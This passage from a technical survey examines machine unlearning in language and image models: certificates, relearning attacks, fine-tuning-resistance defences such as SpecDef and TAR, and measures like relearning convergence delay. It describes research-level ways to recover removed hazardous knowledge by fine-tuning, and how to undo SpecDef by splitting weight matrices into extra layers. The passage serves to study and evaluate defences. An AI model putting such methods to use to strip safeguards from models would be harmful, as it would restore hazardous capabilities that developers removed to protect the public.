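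As with Descent-to-Delete, the certificate for natural forgetting covers only the noisy published copy, so it does not apply if someone obtains the internal weights and fine-tunes them. Hu, Duan and Zhang also provide a version that covers the internal weights.

### One model drawn from a distribution

Even when every assumption holds, a certificate only limits how often the unlearning procedure produces a bad model, and a developer usually publishes just one model. If a relearning attack with a fixed recipe and random seed works on that model, it works for everyone who downloads it.

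If a developer runs a certified method ten times and publishes the most accurate model, the certificate for one run does not cover the published model, because choosing among the runs is part of the procedure. For methods such as noisy fine-tuning, the standard bound for all ten runs together has ten times the ε of a single run. If the developer chooses by checking which model remembers something in F, the choice carries information about F.

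*The Unseen Threat* argues that individual models can be easier to tell apart than their certificate implies. According to its Proposition 1, "with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε))", the chances of finding a given adversarial example (an input altered slightly to change a model's answer) differ by a factor of at least e^(2ε) between particular models drawn from the two distributions.

Proposition 1 treats an upper bound as an exact probability. The lemma behind it shows only that the ratio between the two probabilities of drawing a given model lies between e^(−2ε) and e^(2ε) with probability at least 1 − 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). The chance of a larger gap is therefore at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), and it may be zero. For example, if the ratio never exceeds e^ε for any model, the two distributions satisfy the definition for every δ, and no model falls outside the range.

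Proposition 2, which the paper presents as proof that the two models must disagree, uses the same figure in a lower bound. It also assumes that the models already agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. Even if the step from the lemma were valid, the proposition would guarantee only about a 0.00003 probability of disagreement at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

The experiments do not depend on the propositions. For each removed image, the researchers made 100 copies with random noise and compared how often one unlearned model and one retrained model gave the right label. A ratio of these two rates above 1 means the unlearned model recognises more of the copies. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on retained images alone left the ratio nearly as high as the original model's, and adding noise at each step lowered it. These results agree with the relearning times for the same two methods. They are evidence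 that particular uncertified models kept information about the removed images, though some of the differences may be due to chance.

The paper's own method also trains the model to misclassify slightly altered copies of the removed images. It brought the ratio close to 1 for very small changes and lowered it for larger ones. According to the paper, protecting against larger changes makes the loss less smooth and raises the ε that a noise-based proof can give.

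Their example of the risk is a person who withdraws from a palm-recognition payment system. If the deployed model still accepts a slightly altered image of that palm, someone could use the image to pay, even if most other runs of the same unlearning procedure would have produced models that reject it.

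## Can a model resist relearning better than a retrained one?

A model can resist relearning better than a retrained one, but such a model cannot have a certificate with small ε and δ, because a certificate limits the difference between the two models in both directions. In *DETER*, for example, a 1,030-million-parameter model suppressed during pretraining needed an average of 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens to reach parity, while the filtered model of the same size needed 0.10 million.

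Suppose an attacker stops after 0.5 million tokens, and by then reaches parity with 99% of filtered models and 1% of suppressed ones. If the filtered model stands in for the retrained model R and the suppressed model is U, the certificate requires

0.99 ≤ e^ε · 0.01 + δ

At ε = 1, δ would have to be at least 0.96, which would guarantee almost nothing. With δ at 0.00001, ε would have to be at least 4.6. If the attack never succeeded on a suppressed model, δ would have to be at least 0.99 for any ε. The more resistant model therefore cannot count as equivalent to a retrained one.

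The percentages are only an illustration. With only one pretraining run per model, the researchers measured average token counts, not how often an attack succeeds across runs. The 0.5-million-token cut-off also suits only their two largest models, since the two smaller suppressed models reached parity before it.

A developer who cares only about relearning needs just one of the certificate's two inequalities, the one that stops attacks from succeeding more often on U than on R. In this example, the suppressed model would easily satisfy it, because 0.01 is far below 0.99, so the model would meet the standard of relative unrecoverability for this attack while failing certified unlearning. The other inequality matters more for privacy, because it rules out excess suppression that could reveal the deletion.

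### Resistance without removal

A model can contain no information about a task and still relearn it in one step. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can make a model resist fine-tuning without removing any of the information it learned, by changing the curvature of the loss.

Suppose a model predicts y = ux₁ + wx₂, with u = 1. The developer replaces u with a product c·v, where v = 1,000 and c = 0.001. Every prediction stays the same, but a small change in c now moves the prediction 1,000 times as far as the same change in u did, so the curvature of the loss is a million times greater along c than it was along u. Gradient descent on a parabola diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. An attacker whose data involve both inputs must therefore use a tiny learning rate, at which each step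 closes only about two millionths of the remaining gap between w and its target value. Shrinking that gap tenfold takes more than a million steps.

Their method, SpecDef, does the same to a neural network's weight matrices. Each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α and adds a layer that reverses the extra stretching. In the main language-model tests, the researchers changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. Even at α = 1 billion, no score on four general benchmarks moved by more than one percentage point.

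They attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and scoring them on 255 others. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) doubled, or after 510 steps. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through ELM, an uncertified unlearning method. At α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates wrecked the model within about 20 steps.

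They then applied SpecDef to a Llama model that had not been through any unlearning. At α = 10,000, all fine-tuning runs on this model failed too, within about 30 steps. Before hardening, it answered 51% of the held-out hazardous questions correctly. SpecDef leaves a model's answers almost unchanged, so anyone who downloaded the hardened model could have got about as many correct answers just by asking. Its resistance to fine-tuning was therefore not evidence that hazardous knowledge had been removed.

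Rosati and colleagues count the defence as successful if fine-tuning wrecks the model, because an attacker wants a working one. This is reasonable for judging an attack, but a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own records would also wreck it, because SpecDef blocks training on every kind of data. In their tests on an image generator that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh, the strongest settings stopped it from relearning his style, but all of its images came out black.

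Too little hardening can help the attacker. One test used a model protected by RepNoise, an earlier defence against harmful fine-tuning. At the lowest learning rate, 9.8% of its answers were harmful after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef at α = 1,000, the figure reached about 70% after 40 steps, without a collapse. Rosati and colleagues explain that steeper curvature also makes gradients larger, which speeds up adaptive optimisers such as AdamW until the steps become unstable.

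### What a change of learning rate does

The same relearning attack on ten earlier defences shows how much apparent resistance can depend on the attacker's settings. The table gives the average number of steps to pass 60% accuracy, over three runs. For models that never passed 60%, it gives the accuracy after 510 steps.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
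|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Strongly filtered model | 40.8% | No result | 47.6% after 510 | 126 |

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to resist tampering. An auditor who tested it only at the lowest learning rate would have seen almost no recovery, but at a rate ten times higher, its resistance lasted 66 steps.

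The filtered model, from the biology study by O'Brien and colleagues, resisted relearning longer than any of the unlearned models in the table. But tripling the learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.00003, made it pass 60% after 126 steps on average. O'Brien and colleagues had attacked it for up to 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.00002. The result adds to the suspicion that their learning rate made the model look more resistant than it was.

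The two attacks are not directly comparable, though. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers and tested the model on a screened set of questions. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on questions from the original benchmark and tested the model on other questions from it, so some of the filtered model's gain there may come from learning how the questions were written.

### How an attacker undoes the hardening

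The easiest way to undo SpecDef is to multiply each added layer back into the matrix it compensates for. In the two-input example, the attacker multiplies 0.001 by 1,000 and recovers u. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and did not try to disguise the change, because they also found an attack that works on the whole class of such methods.

They first prove that, if inputs are bounded and the network's other components do not amplify them much, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. They then prove that an attacker can split each matrix into k layers, which reduces the largest singular value from M to M^(1/k). For example, a matrix that stretches its input by up to 1,000,000 becomes three layers that each stretch theirs by up to 100. The network still computes the same function, and an ordinary learning rate works again.

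The attacker needs only a few extra layers to do this. When the researchers hardened one matrix of the Llama model, one extra layer was enough to undo a multiplier (α) of 100,000, two undid 1 million, and three undid 1 billion. These results fit a rule that fine-tuning works once each layer's share of the multiplier falls below some threshold between 316 and 1,000.

Hardening every layer makes the attack take more compute. Rosati and colleagues did this to a 360-million-parameter model with α = 10 million. The added layers had already more than doubled the model's size, to 876 million parameters, and undoing the hardening increased it to about 5 billion. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That would deter someone with a single small graphics card, but the researchers do not expect it to stop a state that wants a weapon. They conclude that slowing convergence cannot give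 a security guarantee, although it may prevent users from removing a model's safeguards by accident.

Their attacker lacks the resources to train from scratch or to distil the model. Distillation is an obvious way around the defence of a hardened model that has lost no knowledge, since a new model with ordinary weights could be trained on its answers. Distilling a filtered model would transfer little hazardous knowledge.

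Removal and hardening are compatible. SpecDef uses only the model's weights and some random choices, so the post-processing argument applies to it. A certified model that is then hardened stays within the same ε and δ of a retrained model hardened in the same way. Compared with an ordinary retrained model, the hardened model fails the certificate, as the suppressed model does, because a fine-tuning run that improves the ordinary model wrecks the hardened one.

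### How many steps can a defender force?

A parabolic loss is the simplest case in which we can calculate exactly how many gradient steps the attacker needs. Let the loss be ½μ(w − w*)², where μ is the curvature and w* is the weight that restores the removed content. Each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − ημ. Suppose ημ = 0.01, and the attack succeeds once the distance is at most 1.

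If unlearning leaves the weight at a distance of 10, the attack takes ln 10 / −ln 0.99, or about 229 steps. Each further factor of 10 adds another 229 steps, so moving the weight a hundred times farther away, to 1,000, only triples the number of steps to about 687. This is a poor tradeoff for a developer, since large changes to the weights usually damage the rest of the model.

Reducing ημ has a much larger effect. At 0.001, the same two attacks take about 2,300 and 6,900 steps. But the attacker chooses η, and at η = 1/μ a single step reaches w* from any distance. In a model with many weights, the steepest direction limits how high the learning rate can be while remaining stable, which makes progress along the flattest direction slow. The condition number is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest. If it is 100 and the attacker sets η to 1 divided by the steepest curvature, ημ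 is 0.01 along the flattest direction, as in the example.

This arithmetic is consistent with the choice Rosati and colleagues made. They rejected pushing the weights farther from the attacker's target because pretrained weights are usually close to a good solution for a new task, and earlier attempts to increase the distance by gradient ascent had not worked. They also rejected trapping the model in a bad local minimum because such minima are rare and random noise in training can move the model out of them.

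### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure of resistance that they can bound mathematically. An attacker starts from the unlearned weights and trains on the forget set F. The measure adds up how far the model's error on F stays above the lowest error that training could reach:

RCD = ∫₀^∞ [Φ(w_t, F) − Φ(w_F, F)] dt

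Here w_t denotes the weights after relearning for time t, w_F denotes the weights after training on F has converged, and Φ is an error such as the loss. On a graph of error against time, RCD is the area between the relearning curve and the error at w_F. In practice, Tran and Woo replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps.

Their bound assumes that training always converges to the best weights, wherever it starts, and that the condition number falls steadily during training. It also assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, whose curvature stays between μ and β everywhere. For gradient descent they then obtain

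0 ≤ RCD ≤ (β/μ) · [L(w) − L(w_F)]

where L(w) is the unlearned model's loss on F. Neural networks break the convexity assumption. Even for a loss that meets every assumption, the inequality has the wrong form for a defender. A guarantee of resistance needs a minimum delay, and the minimum here is zero. The upper limit assures the attacker that relearning will not take longer than a certain amount, and Tran and Woo themselves describe it as the cost that ensures a successful attack.

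The formulas that Rosati and colleagues use to connect curvature with speed have a similar gap. They give a number of steps that is always enough, but a particular attack may finish sooner. With Nesterov's method, a faster version of gradient descent, this number grows only with the square root of the curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature raises it tenfold. The evidence that SpecDef stops ordinary fine-tuning comes from the instability it causes and from the experiments.

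RCD also rises much faster than the number of steps an attacker needs. On the parabola with ημ = 0.01, RCD is about 50 times the starting excess loss. Moving the start from a distance of 10 to 1,000 therefore raises it ten thousandfold, but the attack takes only three times as many steps. This means a badly damaged model can have a high RCD. In tests with a ResNet-50 image classifier, SALUN, an uncertified unlearning method, had a high RCD. After it unlearned a random 30% of the training images, the model's accuracy on the retained images was 57%, compared with 93% for retraining.

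Tran and Woo designed their own unlearning method to raise both factors in the upper limit. At each step it trains on retained data, can apply gradient ascent to the forget set, and blends the weights with a little fresh random noise. On image classifiers it combined high RCD with accuracy close to that of retraining. When they added the same components to two unlearning methods for the image generator Stable Diffusion, the modified versions produced fewer nude images than the originals (25% instead of 50% in one case), but their RCD was up to 4.5% lower, so they relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which their theory of plain gradient descent does not cover, though an attacker can choose any optimiser.

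### Directions that relearning restores slowly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for resistance to relearning in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these activations vary most across the forget set, and a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning changed the activations mainly along the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

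Their analysis gives an approximate formula for the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse along a direction with variance σ²:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a positive constant. If cσ² is 0.1, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of that variance, 30 steps reverse 3%, and 95% takes 3,000 steps. As on the parabola, the remaining gap shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and the factor depends on the direction.

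Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, which steers unlearning towards the minor ones. They tested this method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), with Deeb and Roger's attack, which fine-tunes the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and scores it on the rest. The table shows their strongest combination of earlier methods with and without MCU. It combines MLP Breaking, which pushes activations away from their original pattern, with CIR, which removes common directions from the weight updates.

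| Facts | Original accuracy | Without MCU, before and after attack | With MCU, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP computer security | 57.6% | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Years of historical events | 68.4% | 32.7%, then 39.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The model's general knowledge barely changed, and accuracy on the biology questions stayed near the 25% that guessing would give. Removing the dominant directions also worked better than removing the same number of middling or random ones, which supports the proposed mechanism. But most of the improvement depended on the combination. Adding MCU to RMU alone reduced accuracy on the computer-security questions after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%. On the biology questions, removing just two directions left the model easier to attack than removing none,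 with 36.7% accuracy after the attack instead of 29.7%. The comparison did not include a retrained model, so it cannot show whether any of these models resisted relearning better than one.

The formula approximates the effort an attacker needs but does not give a lower bound on it. It treats the network as a linear function of its weights near the starting point, which becomes less accurate as an attack moves the weights farther. It also assumes that training on one piece of text changes the activations on every other piece in the same simple way, and that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. The constant c depends on the step size, so a higher learning rate speeds up recovery until training becomes unstable.

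Xiao and colleagues state that the minor directions stay "effectively unrecovered under any bounded budget". Their formula does not support this, because every direction with some variance recovers if T is large enough. They add that updates along the minor directions mostly cancel, because these directions encode details specific to each text. This argument applies to an attacker who has only related material, but an attacker who has the deleted documents has those details too. The formula also measures how closely the activations return to their original values, but an attacker needs only correct answers, which the model might produce from different activations.

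### Guarantees of cost

Rosati and colleagues report that no existing method for resisting fine-tuning has a theoretical guarantee. They suggest that future guarantees might come from conventional security methods, such as functional encryption, which lets someone compute a particular result without seeing the underlying data, or hardware that verifies which software is running. These methods would restrict what people can do with the weights, so a protected model would no longer be open in the usual sense.

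An attacker with the removed documents, a general corpus and enough compute can ignore the released weights and train a new model from scratch, and nothing the developer does to the released model can prevent this. Calling knowledge unrecoverable can therefore only mean that an attacker needs some minimum amount of resources to recover it, which is why Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers with the largest budgets from their definition.

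An attacker can avoid the released model, so no such guarantee can promise to require more effort than the easiest alternative. That alternative may take much less effort than training from scratch. If another developer has published an equally capable model without filtering its data, the attacker can download that one, and hardening the first model adds no protection against this attacker.

Current defences can be overcome with far less training than it takes to build a model from scratch. Pretraining the largest suppressed model in *DETER* again would have taken about 10,000 times as many tokens as bringing it to parity. That figure reflects only the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack could need fewer tokens. A guarantee would have to cover the best possible attack within the budget. If someone proved such a guarantee for retrained models, certified unlearning would extend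 it to the unlearned model, weakened by ε and δ.
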